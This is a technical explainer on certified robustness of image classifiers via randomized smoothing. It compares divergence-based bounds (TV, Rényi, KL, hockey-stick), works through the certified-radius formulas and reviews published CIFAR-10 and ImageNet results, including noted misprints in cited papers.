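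Attackers therefore calculate the gradient, which is how the network's error changes with each pixel value, take a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeat. This often finds a harmful perturbation, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Pinot and colleagues note that nobody can solve the attacker's maximization problem exactly in practice. An attack gives only a lower bound on the largest divergence, and the definition of robustness requires an upper bound. Adding random noise to the input lets us prove an upper bound without searching.

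### Carrying a bound from the input to the output

Suppose a model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and passes the result to a network h. The original photograph x becomes a draw U from a Gaussian centred on x, and the altered photograph x + τ becomes a draw V from a Gaussian of the same width centred on x + τ. If these two distributions overlap heavily, most noisy images could have come from either photograph, and h receives only the noisy image.

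The data processing inequality makes this precise. For TV and for Rényi divergences, any function h satisfies

D(h(U), h(V)) ≤ D(U, V),

where D compares the distributions of the two random quantities. The reason is that h sorts the noisy images into groups, one per label, and grouping never increases TV, as with the texts grouped by meaning.

Merging a group of outcomes cannot increase the Rényi divergence of order β > 1. If the group has total probabilities p and q under the two distributions, then by Jensen's inequality its terms pᵢ^β qᵢ^(1−β) sum to at least p^β q^(1−β), the term that replaces them after merging.

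The inequality covers everything the model does after adding the noise, including clipping, rounding and any number of layers, but nothing it does before. If the model adds the noise at a hidden layer, the relevant distance is Δ instead of α, where Δ is the furthest that a perturbation of size α can move the hidden representation. The 2019 theorem of Pinot and colleagues has this form. Its bound depends on the layers before the noise and not on those after it, but using it requires an upper limit for Δ.

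The Wasserstein distance satisfies no such inequality, because h can map two inputs to outputs that are further apart than the inputs were. Noise doesn't reduce the distance at the input either. Shifting every noisy image by τ turns the first distribution into the second and moves each image a distance of ‖τ‖. No other plan has a smaller average distance, because the means of the two distributions are ‖τ‖ apart. Applying h can then multiply the distance by up to L, the Lipschitz constant of h, which is the largest change in output per unit change in input. If each of ten layers can double a distance, L may be as high as 1,024, and the bound for α = 0.5 is then 512.

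### The Gaussian formulas

We can find the divergence between the two noisy images by splitting the noise into its component along τ and the components at right angles to it. The right-angle components have the same distribution in both cases, so they contribute nothing. The divergence is therefore the one between two Gaussians on a line, with standard deviation σ and centres a = ‖τ‖ apart, so it depends on σ and a but not on the number of pixels.

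For the Rényi divergence of order β, multiply the first density to the power β by the second to the power 1 − β. Put the first centre at 0. Completing the square in the exponent gives

−[βz² + (1 − β)(z − a)²]/(2σ²) = −(z − (1 − β)a)²/(2σ²) + β(β − 1)a²/(2σ²).

The first term on the right belongs to another Gaussian density, which integrates to 1. The integral is therefore exp(β(β − 1)a²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β − 1 leaves βa²/(2σ²). This grows with a, so the largest permitted perturbation gives the bound for all of them:

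Dᵦ ≤ βα²/(2σ²).

For TV, the first density is the larger one at every point closer to the first centre, that is, for z below a/2. This half-line has probability Φ(a/2σ) under the first Gaussian and 1 − Φ(a/2σ) under the second, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Subtracting, and again taking the largest a, gives

TV ≤ 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1.

With α = σ = 0.5, this is 2Φ(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.383. The KL bound is 0.5, and the conversion formula that Pinot and colleagues use turns it into a TV bound of 0.487. The next table repeats the comparison for other ratios of α to σ.

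| α/σ | KL bound | TV, exact formula | TV, converted from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.683 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.866 | 0.992 |

Even the best possible conversion from KL to TV would hardly help, since it gives a bound of 0.486 at a KL of 0.5. To guarantee a TV distance of at most 0.1, a developer needs σ ≈ 4.0α using the exact formula, but σ ≈ 5.0α when converting from a KL bound. The extra noise reduces accuracy and isn't needed for the guarantee.

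For Gaussian noise, TV and Rényi divergence both have one-line formulas, and the TV formula gives the better TV guarantee. Pinot and colleagues preferred Rényi in 2019 partly because TV was hard to compute, but that reason doesn't apply here. In 2021 they derived the TV formula and noted that converting a Rényi bound to a TV bound is not always tight.

The value 0.383 is also the smallest bound that anyone can prove without using information about the network. A classifier whose boundary runs halfway between x and x + τ, at right angles to τ, gives one label with probability 0.691 before the perturbation and 0.309 after it, a change of 0.383 before rounding the two probabilities. A real network's output may change much less.

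The Rényi formula is misprinted in the 2021 paper. The theorem gives the bound as βα²/(2σ), but the correct bound, derived in its proof, is βα²/(2σ²). Pinot and colleagues repeated the error in the 2022 journal version. With α = σ = 0.5, the printed formula would give a KL of 0.25 and hence a TV distance of at most 0.349, which the classifier just described exceeds.

### Other noise and repeated answers

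The Rényi divergence is more useful when the noise isn't Gaussian. Laplace noise with scale b has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), so shifting one pixel value by t changes the log density by at most |t|/b. Over a whole image, the log density changes by at most the sum of the absolute pixel changes divided by b. If that sum is at most α, the maximum divergence is at most α/b, so no output can become more than e^(α/b) times as likely, a guarantee that Gaussian noise can't give.

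The 2019 theorem extends this argument to many members of the exponential family, whose densities have the form

exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ − u(θ) + k(z)).

Here θ is a parameter, t and k are fixed functions, and u(θ) makes the density integrate to 1. If t changes by at most ω_t and k by at most ω_k when z moves by the distance in question, every Rényi divergence is at most ‖θ‖ω_t + ω_k. For Laplace noise in one dimension, t(z) = |z|, θ = −1/b and k is constant, which gives α/b again. Gaussian noise also belongs to the family, but it needs its own proof because its t includes z², whose slope is unbounded. Noise that takes only positive values fails because a shift makes some noisy images possible for only one of the two photographs. The Rényi divergence is then infinite in one direction, while TV stays below 1.

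The Laplace and Gaussian bounds aren't directly comparable, because the Laplace bound measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes and the Gaussian bound by its Euclidean length. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by about 0.009, and the absolute changes add up to about 28.

Rényi also helps when a user receives several answers, each with fresh noise. Rényi bounds of the same order add up over the answers, even if the system mixes types of noise or chooses later noise based on earlier answers. TV usually has no simple formula for these cases. Adding the separate TV bounds is valid but loose, and at 0.383 per answer the sum exceeds 1 after three answers. For ten answers with identical Gaussian noise, however, the exact TV formula still works. Ten draws are as informative as one draw with a shift √10 times as large,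 so for α = σ the TV bound is 0.886. The KL bounds add up to 5, which converts to a TV bound of 0.995.

### Rényi bounds on the error under attack

A TV bound of ε limits the rise in the error rate to ε. Pinot and colleagues prove two counterparts for Rényi divergence. If a model is (α, ε)-robust at some order β above 1, then

error under attack ≤ (e^ε × ordinary error)^((β−1)/β).

It follows from Hölder's inequality, which shows that an event with probability q under one distribution has probability at most (e^D q)^((β−1)/β) under another, where D is the Rényi divergence of order β with the second distribution placed first. The event here is a wrong answer. They comment that multiplicative factors are hard to analyse, but Gaussian noise makes the analysis easy, because ε = βα²/(2σ²) for every order and one is free to choose the best. Writing L for ln(1/ordinary error), the best order is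 β = √(2L) × σ/α, provided this exceeds 1, and the bound becomes

error under attack ≤ exp(−(√L − α/(σ√2))²).

For α = σ, it compares with the TV bound as follows.

| Ordinary error | Rényi bound, best order | TV bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 38.4% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 39.3% |
| 5% | 35.1% | 43.3% |
| 15% | 63.8% | 53.3% |

The Rényi bound is better than the TV bound for ordinary errors below about 8%, because it protects against rare outputs and the TV bound does not. This advantage, rather than ease of computation, is the strongest reason to use Rényi with Gaussian noise.

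The additive bound involves the Shannon entropy H(m(x)) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied:

error under attack − ordinary error ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × E[e^(−H(m(x)))],

where E is the average over inputs from the data. To prove it, draw one answer from P = m(x) and an independent one from Q = m(x + τ). The error can rise only as far as the two answers disagree. They agree with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ, which by Jensen's inequality is at least exp(Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ) = exp(−KL(P‖Q) − H(P)).

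Drawing the answers independently makes the bound loose, because the bound then includes disagreement that comes only from sampling. For the photograph with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.613, so the bound would allow the error to rise by 0.458 even if a perturbation changed nothing. The bound can still be tighter than the TV bound when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. At α/σ = 0.5 and zero entropy, it is 0.118, compared with 0.197 for TV. At α = σ, it is always looser than the TV bound, because it is at least 0.393.

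### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The experiments of Pinot and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much accuracy a network loses in exchange for a guarantee of this kind. For their 2019 paper, the team trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other 10,000. They scaled pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, and added noise during training as well as testing so that the test images would resemble those the network had learned from.

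They ran three gradient-based attacks. ElasticNet and Carlini–Wagner look for small perturbations that cause an error, measuring size mainly by the sum of absolute changes and by Euclidean length respectively. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most damaging perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a set amount, here 0.06. Pinot and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Noise | No attack | ElasticNet | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
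|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.384 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.193 | 0.294 | 0.408 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.448 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Laplace, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.464 | 0.494 | 0.589 |

They also compared the noisy networks with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 0.873 without an attack and 0.456 under PGD. A network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.32 scored 0.876 and 0.566. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, an adversarially trained network did better under PGD, with an accuracy of 0.239 against 0.061 for a network with noise at σ = 0.1.

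Scores measured under particular attacks do not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Subtracting the TV bound from the accuracy without an attack gives a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of Euclidean length α, apart from sampling error in the test set.

| σ | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed at α = 0.1 | Guaranteed at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.716 | 0.124 |
| 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.311 |
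| 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.744 | 0.441 |

More noise therefore isn't always better. Against perturbations of length 0.1, σ = 0.32 gives a slightly higher floor than σ = 0.5.

The 2021 paper reports a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at α = 0.5, without giving σ. At σ = 0.5, the TV bound yields 0.441, and the entropy bound can't improve on it because α = σ. The paper's formula for the entropy bound repeats the theorem's misprint, which makes the bound look stronger than it is at this noise level. It is unclear whether the misprint also affected the reported 0.45, so 0.441 is safer to quote. The paper calls the guarantees insufficient for perturbations longer than 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or 0.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

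The guarantee is too weak to usefully bound the PGD scores. A change of 0.06 in each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 3.3, and at σ = 0.5 the TV bound for that length is 0.999, close to the maximum possible TV of 1. The score of 0.587 under PGD therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the attack found perturbations close to the worst ones.

### How strong the attacks were

Attacking a noisy network takes more work than attacking a fixed one because the gradient changes with each draw of the noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradients over many draws before each step. The average gradient is the gradient of the average loss, so the attacker is searching for one perturbation that works well across the noise. This matches the definition of error under attack, which lets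 the attacker choose a single perturbation before the model draws its noise.

Pinot and colleagues averaged over 80 draws at each step, which was more than was usual at the time. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the usual number as around 10 to 30, though its own randomized defense needed about 150 draws before its predictions were stable enough to evaluate. Pinot and colleagues acknowledged that far more than 80 draws would weaken their results, but pointed out that accuracy could never fall below the bounds they had proved.

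Their detailed results give another reason for caution, because PGD was still making progress when it stopped. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.32, accuracy was 0.720 after 10 steps, 0.641 after 15 and 0.566 after 20. It would have levelled off if the search had been close to the worst perturbation. The network without noise also kept an accuracy of 0.384, which suggests that PGD was weak even without randomness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking for this problem by fixing the noise at one draw and attacking the resulting deterministic network. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

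*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) confirms that the number of draws an attack uses matters. The paper tested attacks using between 1 and 1,000 draws on several kinds of random network, including some with Gaussian noise on the input, and more draws lowered the accuracy of every model. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, a network with noise of variance 0.1 scored 88.3% without an attack and 39.7% under an attack of length 1.5 that used 100 draws. Averaging over more draws at prediction time gave no protection. Accuracy under this attack stayed between 39.7% and 40.6% whether the network averaged over 1 draw or 100.

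Däubener and Fischer also argue that however many draws an attacker uses, the direction that would fool a particular prediction remains unknown, because the model draws fresh noise when it makes that prediction. They did not retest the CIFAR-10 networks, so their results don't show how far the 0.587 figure would fall, only that such a figure means little without the number of draws used to obtain it.

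Other randomized defences have had similar trouble. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* finds that evaluations with a standard adaptive version of PGD had greatly overstated the robustness of models that pick one of several networks at random. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that evaluations can be misleading when a random transformation of the image blocks the gradient. Adding Gaussian noise doesn't block the gradient, so that problem shouldn't arise here. These findings don't affect the floor of 0.441, which holds for any attack of length 0.5, however many draws it uses.

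### Why the TV bound says little about numbers

Suppose the network returns a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of a label. With α = σ = 0.5, the TV bound is still 0.383. The scores span 100 points, so the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions is at most 38.3 points.

That worst case occurs, for example, when a network returns 0 on one side of a boundary and 100 on the other, with the boundary halfway between x and x + τ. The perturbation raises the probability of 100 from 0.309 to 0.691 and the average score from 30.9 to 69.1. If the network returned 50.00 and 50.01 instead, TV would still be 0.383, but the average would move by less than 0.004 points.

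Adding more noise is impractical. Lowering the limit to 1 point this way requires a TV of at most 0.01, and therefore σ ≈ 20. Pixel values span a range of only 2, so noise of that size would leave almost nothing of the photograph.

A limit on the slope of the network is far more useful. If the score changes by at most 2 points per unit of Euclidean length, a perturbation of length 0.5 can move it by at most 1 point, with or without noise. But this guarantee requires a proof of the limit for the actual network. The simplest method is to multiply the limits for the separate layers, which in a deep network can easily give a bound above 38.3 points. The TV bound is then tighter, though both guarantees are poor.

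## How the choice of divergence changes the perturbation size that can be certified

The bounds from added noise limit how far a perturbation of a given size can move the output distribution. Users of randomized smoothing see only the label that a noisy network returns most often, so they instead want to know how large a perturbation must be before that label could change. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, and that size is the certified radius. For the same network, noise and photograph, the radius depends on which divergence the proof uses.

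### The certificate for one prediction

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any network h. Their smoothed classifier answers with the label that h is most likely to return for x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the answer stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

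R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability p. For the photograph with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.470.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) uses 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. The remaining probability, 1 − p_A, serves as an upper limit for p_B. The number of copies caps the radius, because even if the model labels all 100,000 "cat", the lower limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ.

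Replacing p_B by 1 − p_A shortens the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which lowers the certified radius for the photograph from 0.470 to 0.421. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the shorter formula certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less, while the longer one still can. For example, with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the longer formula gives a radius of 0.179.

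A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, and AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) stresses that the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

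### Certification as an optimization problem

Let φ(z) be +1 if the network gives the noisy image z the top label, −1 if it gives the rival label, and 0 otherwise. The average of φ over the noise is the probability of the top label minus the probability of the rival. Certifying the prediction requires showing that this average stays positive for every altered photograph within the radius.

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) replaces the impractical search over altered photographs with a much easier problem. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to noise on a model's parameters. In the argument below, μ is the distribution of the noisy original image.

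1. Choose an f-divergence and find an ε such that every permitted perturbation gives a noisy image whose distribution is within ε of μ. For KL and Gaussian noise, ε is α²/(2σ²), as derived earlier.
2. Allow the attacker to use any distribution ν with D(ν‖μ) ≤ ε, whether or not an altered photograph could produce it. If the lead is positive for all of these, it is positive for the ones that the attacker can actually reach.
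3. Describe ν by the ratio r(z) = ν(z)/μ(z). The task is now to minimize the average of r(z)φ(z) under μ, with the average of f(r(z)) at most ε and the average of r(z) equal to 1. This problem is convex in r, even though the network is not convex in the pixels.
4. Give each constraint a price, λ for the divergence and κ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. At fixed prices, the worst r(z) can be found separately for each image, and it depends only on whether φ(z) is +1, −1 or 0.

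The result is the dual problem. Writing f*(u) for the maximum of uv − λf(v) over v ≥ 0, the smallest possible lead is

max over λ ≥ 0 and κ of: κ − λε − p_A f*(κ − 1) − p_B f*(κ + 1) − (1 − p_A − p_B) f*(κ).

If this is positive, the rival can't overtake. The calculation depends on the network only through p_A and p_B, which a tester can estimate by running it, so the method works for a black-box model. The search has only two variables, λ and κ, however many pixels the image has. Numerical error is easy to handle because any values of λ and κ give a valid lower bound on the lead. The setup resembles distributionally robust optimization, with the noisy image in place of the training data.

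For KL, f(v) = v ln v and f*(u) = λ exp(u/λ − 1). Setting the derivatives to zero gives a condition that needs no numerical search:

ε ≤ −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

Suppose the network labels noisy images "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. The condition allows a KL of up to 0.511. At that value, the worst ν makes every noisy image that the network calls "cat" 0.56 times as likely as before and every other image 5 times as likely, so the two labels tie. No shifted Gaussian has this form, so no altered photograph could produce it. Allowing such distributions in step 2 makes the certified radius smaller than it needs to be, by an amount that depends on the divergence.

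### The hockey-stick divergence and the exact radius

One family of divergences avoids this loss. The hockey-stick divergence of order γ ≥ 1 is

H_γ(ν‖μ) = max over events A of [ν(A) − γμ(A)].

The hockey-stick divergence gets its name from the graph of max(0, v − γ), which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. At γ = 1, the divergence equals the total variation (TV) distance.

In the two-label example, let A be the set of noisy images that the network doesn't call "cat", so that μ(A) = 0.1. The definition gives

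ν(A) ≤ 0.1γ + H_γ(ν‖μ)

for every γ, and a tester can use whichever γ gives the lowest bound. "Cat" stays on top as long as that bound is below one half.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that the bound given by the best γ cannot be improved without knowing more about the network. Among all events with probability 0.1 under μ, the set of images whose ratio ν/μ exceeds some cutoff t has the highest probability under ν. Any other event with the same probability under μ must replace some of these images with images whose ratio is below t, which lowers its probability under ν. This event also attains the maximum in the definition of H_t, so the bound is an equality at γ = t. A network that misclassifies exactly these images would have the same top probability and reach the bound.

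With Gaussian noise, the ratio rises steadily in the direction of the perturbation. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.9) from the photograph. A shift of length a raises the probability of the region beyond the boundary from 0.1 to 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − a/σ). This probability reaches one half when a = σΦ⁻¹(0.9), which is Cohen and colleagues' radius for two labels. They also prove that for any longer perturbation, some network with the same probabilities changes its answer.

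Dvijotham and colleagues proved that their framework gives the exact answer if it constrains hockey-stick divergences of all orders at once. But they used these divergences only for Gaussian noise, because KL and Rényi divergences are much easier to calculate for many other kinds of noise.

### Four radii for the same prediction

For the two-label example with σ = 0.5, we calculate the radius in the same way for each divergence. We first find the smallest divergence needed to change (0.9, 0.1) into a tie, (0.5, 0.5). The radius is the shift a at which the divergence between the two noisy images equals that value.

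| Divergence | Smallest value that allows a tie | Value for a shift of a | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey-stick, all orders | – | – | 0.641 |
| TV | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 2Φ(a) − 1 | 0.524 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 0.799 | 3a² | 0.516 |
| KL | −ln(2√0.09) = 0.511 | 2a² | 0.505 |

The hockey-stick radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.2816 = 0.641. At this distance, the best order is γ = 2.27, which gives a bound of exactly 0.227 + 0.273 = 0.5. TV allows only γ = 1, where the bound is 0.1 + 0.478 = 0.578, so it can't rule out a change of label at this distance.

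KL and Rényi lose more in this example because they limit an average over all noisy images, and reweighting whole groups of images can change the label probabilities more than a Gaussian shift does for the same average. The best Rényi order is close to 1.5. Order 2, which is equivalent to chi-squared, gives exactly the same radius as KL, which is order 1, because with two labels both the divergence needed for a tie and the divergence produced by a given shift are twice as large at order 2 as at order 1.

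The KL figures take the altered image's distribution as the first argument. With the arguments swapped, a tie requires a KL of only 0.368, and the radius falls to 0.429. KL between equally wide Gaussians is the same in both directions, so a tester can use whichever direction gives the larger radius.

The ranking changes with the top probability:

| Top probability | Exact | TV | Rényi, best order | KL |
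|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.75 | 0.337 | 0.319 | 0.270 | 0.268 |
| 0.90 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.505 |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 0.659 | 0.954 | 0.898 |

When the vote is close, the best Rényi order γ is near 1 and TV is almost exact. At a top probability of 0.99, the best order is about 15 and TV performs badly. TV can never certify a perturbation larger than 1.35σ, because a TV distance of one half would allow a tie even if the network had always given the same answer before the perturbation. Rényi certifies larger perturbations than TV when the top probability is above about 0.91, and KL does above about 0.92.

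### What the published comparisons found

Hayes compared KL, Hellinger, chi-squared, TV, Rényi and the Bhattacharyya distance, which is half the Rényi divergence of order 1/2. Hayes ranked Rényi at its best order first, then chi-squared, then Hellinger and Bhattacharyya tied, then KL. All of these give a larger radius than the first certificate for smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues derived from differential privacy. That certificate gives a radius of only 0.195 in the example with a top probability of 0.9.

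Two entries in Hayes's table of formulas are wrong for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The KL entry uses a variance of σ²/2, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.505 to 0.357. With the right variance, KL gives the same radius as chi-squared for two labels and a larger one than Hellinger (0.472), so the lower part of the ranking doesn't hold. The TV entry divides the lead by 2 instead of 4. As printed, it gives 1.28, twice the largest provable radius. Hayes's description of TV as nearly exact for close votes and weak for confident ones matches the corrected formula.

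Hayes also tested certificates on 400 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a noise scale of 0.25. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the KL certificate certified about as many images as a Rényi certificate, more than the differential privacy certificate, and fewer than Cohen and colleagues' formula. An attack on the CIFAR-10 images, which averaged gradients over 1,000 noisy copies, needed perturbations 2 to 2.5 times as long as the KL radius. Hayes could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Using KL instead of the exact formula explains only a factor of 1.25 to 1.33 of this gap at the probabilities that 100,000 runs can establish. The rest must come from the attack or from features of the network that its top probability does not reflect.

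A looser divergence saves no computing time with Gaussian noise, because all the certificates use the same 100,000 runs of the network and evaluating any of the formulas afterwards takes almost no time. Dvijotham and colleagues reported gains in either computing time or certified robustness on several image tasks and an audio task, but their framework also covers other types of noise and perturbation. They also proposed a "full-information" version, which collects many statistics about the network's behaviour instead of only the top probabilities. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), this version is 100 times slower.

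More recent work has settled on the exact formula for this standard case. *Position* (2025), a critique of the security that certificates provide, finds that certificates based on the worst possible network perform better than those based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses Cohen and colleagues' radius as its certificate for Gaussian noise. If the output is a label, the noise is Gaussian and the perturbation is measured by Euclidean length, there is no good reason to certify through KL, Rényi or TV.

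### Noise for which TV or maximum divergence is exact

With other noise, a single familiar divergence can give the exact radius. Suppose the noise on each pixel value is uniform between −b and b, and the size of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute changes to the pixel values. A perturbation of size a changes the distribution of the noisy image by at most a/(2b) in TV, so "cat" remains the most likely class if a is below 2b(p_A − ½). Yang and colleagues list this bound as the exact radius. KL and Rényi divergences of order 1 or more are infinite here, so they can't certify any perturbation.

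For Laplace noise of scale b, maximum divergence gives the exact radius. The divergence is at most a/b, as before, so the probability of "not cat" stays below one half if a is less than b ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). All three kinds of noise in the table have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Noise | Divergence that gives the exact radius | Radius at p_A = 0.90 | Radius at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | TV | 0.693 | 0.849 |
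| Gaussian | Hockey-stick, with an order that depends on p_A | 0.641 | 1.163 |
| Laplace | Maximum divergence | 0.569 | 1.383 |

These figures assume that the network has the same top probability under each kind of noise, which is rarely true. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, uniform noise gave the best certified accuracy for this type of perturbation, mostly because image networks trained better with it.

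Yang and colleagues also show that, whatever the noise, a certificate that uses only the top probability can't give useful accuracy if the attacker may change each of d pixel values by more than order 1/√d. With Gaussian noise, the radius of 0.641 allows a change of only 0.0116 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values. The hockey-stick family already gives the strongest guarantee that can be proved from the top probability, so switching to another divergence doesn't help, and a larger radius requires more information about the network.

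### When a looser divergence is still useful

The variance of the network's scores is one such piece of information. Let g(z) be the network's score for "cat", between 0 and 1, and suppose the classifier averages these scores instead of counting votes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score can change by at most √(χ² × variance of g), so it stays above one half if

χ² < (average of g − ½)² / (variance of g).

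If every score is 0 or 1 and the average is 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the radius is 0.505, the same as before. If the scores have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit on chi-squared rises from 1.78 to 16 and the radius to 0.842. This is larger than the "exact" radius of 0.641, which is exact only when nothing but the average is known. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses a certificate of this kind for binary inputs, with noise that flips bits at random. Chi-squared is convenient there because 1 + χ² multiplies over independent components. Exact methods also exist for some discrete inputs. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives algorithms for computing exact certificates when an attacker can change a limited number of components.

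A looser divergence may also be the only one that a tester can bound. Dvijotham and colleagues' framework allows "arbitrary noise", but step 1 still requires an ε that someone has to derive by hand for each combination of noise and perturbation. Yang and colleagues point out that this restricts the framework in practice, and that its results for Laplace noise are looser than their own.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) studies smoothing that keeps only noisy images from a permitted set, so the noise is no longer Gaussian. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, a Rényi certificate certified 892 correct predictions at a radius of 0.2. These included every prediction that a competing certificate covered and 167 that it missed. Both certificates used the same label counts, so the difference comes entirely from their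 formulas. Ordinary smoothing without the filter certified more images at every radius the paper reports, so the result supports using Rényi divergence within filtered smoothing but doesn't support filtering itself.

KL is most useful when the perturbation passes through many random steps before it affects a prediction. Xie and colleagues study federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. Some clients may tamper with their data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify any input containing a particular pattern. After each round of training, the server scales the parameter vector down to length ρ if it is longer than that, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At test time, 1,000 noisy copies of the final model vote on each label.

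The certificate has to compare the final model with the one that untampered data would have produced. Xie and colleagues first bound the KL divergence between the two models in the round of the attack. Each later round then multiplies the bound by at most

2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1.

This factor is the TV distance between two noisy parameter vectors whose centres are 2ρ apart, the furthest the server allows. With ρ = σ, the factor is 0.683, and ten clean rounds reduce the bound to about 2% of its initial value. If ρ is much larger than σ, the factor is close to 1 and further rounds barely reduce the bound.

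If the top two labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, the vote's winner cannot change while the KL divergence is below 0.316. Converting KL to TV first lowers that limit to about 0.18. Cohen and colleagues' formula doesn't apply here because it requires two fixed centres a known distance apart, but the noise from earlier rounds makes the centres random. The proof requires a convex loss function, so Xie and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, using loan records and handwritten characters, not on deep networks.

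If the attacker changes only the input, adding noise to the parameters isn't by itself a reason to use KL. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to both the weights and the input, and certifies the vote with a KL-type radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also covers noisy weights, because it allows the base classifier h to be random, and it would give a larger radius for the same probabilities. The simple KL formula may still suit Jin and colleagues' main aim, which is to bound the error rate on unseen data for all perturbations within the certified radius.

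### Certificates for numerical outputs

A risk score from 0 to 100 has no top label, but "the score is at most 40" is an event, and the exact bound for Gaussian noise applies to every event. Let F(t) be the probability that the noisy network's score for the original scan is at most t. For a perturbation of length a, the corresponding probability for the altered scan lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(t)) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(t)) + a/σ).

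Cohen and colleagues mention a more general form of this result, for any function with values between 0 and 1. Applying the result at every t gives a certificate for each quantile. The median score for the altered scan must lie between the Φ(−a/σ) and Φ(a/σ) quantiles of the original scores. With a = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles.

For example, suppose that under noise with σ = 0.5, the scores for a scan have a median of 44 and 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of 42 and 47. Then no perturbation of length 0.5 or less can move the median outside the range between those percentiles. The TV bound for the same noise allowed the average of a 100-point score to move by 38.3 points. The quantile certificate is much tighter because it uses the scores that the network actually produces, while the TV bound uses only the range of possible scores. If the network instead gave 0 in half of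 the runs and 100 in the other half, the certified range would be 0 to 100, and a small perturbation could move the median from 0 to 100 or back.

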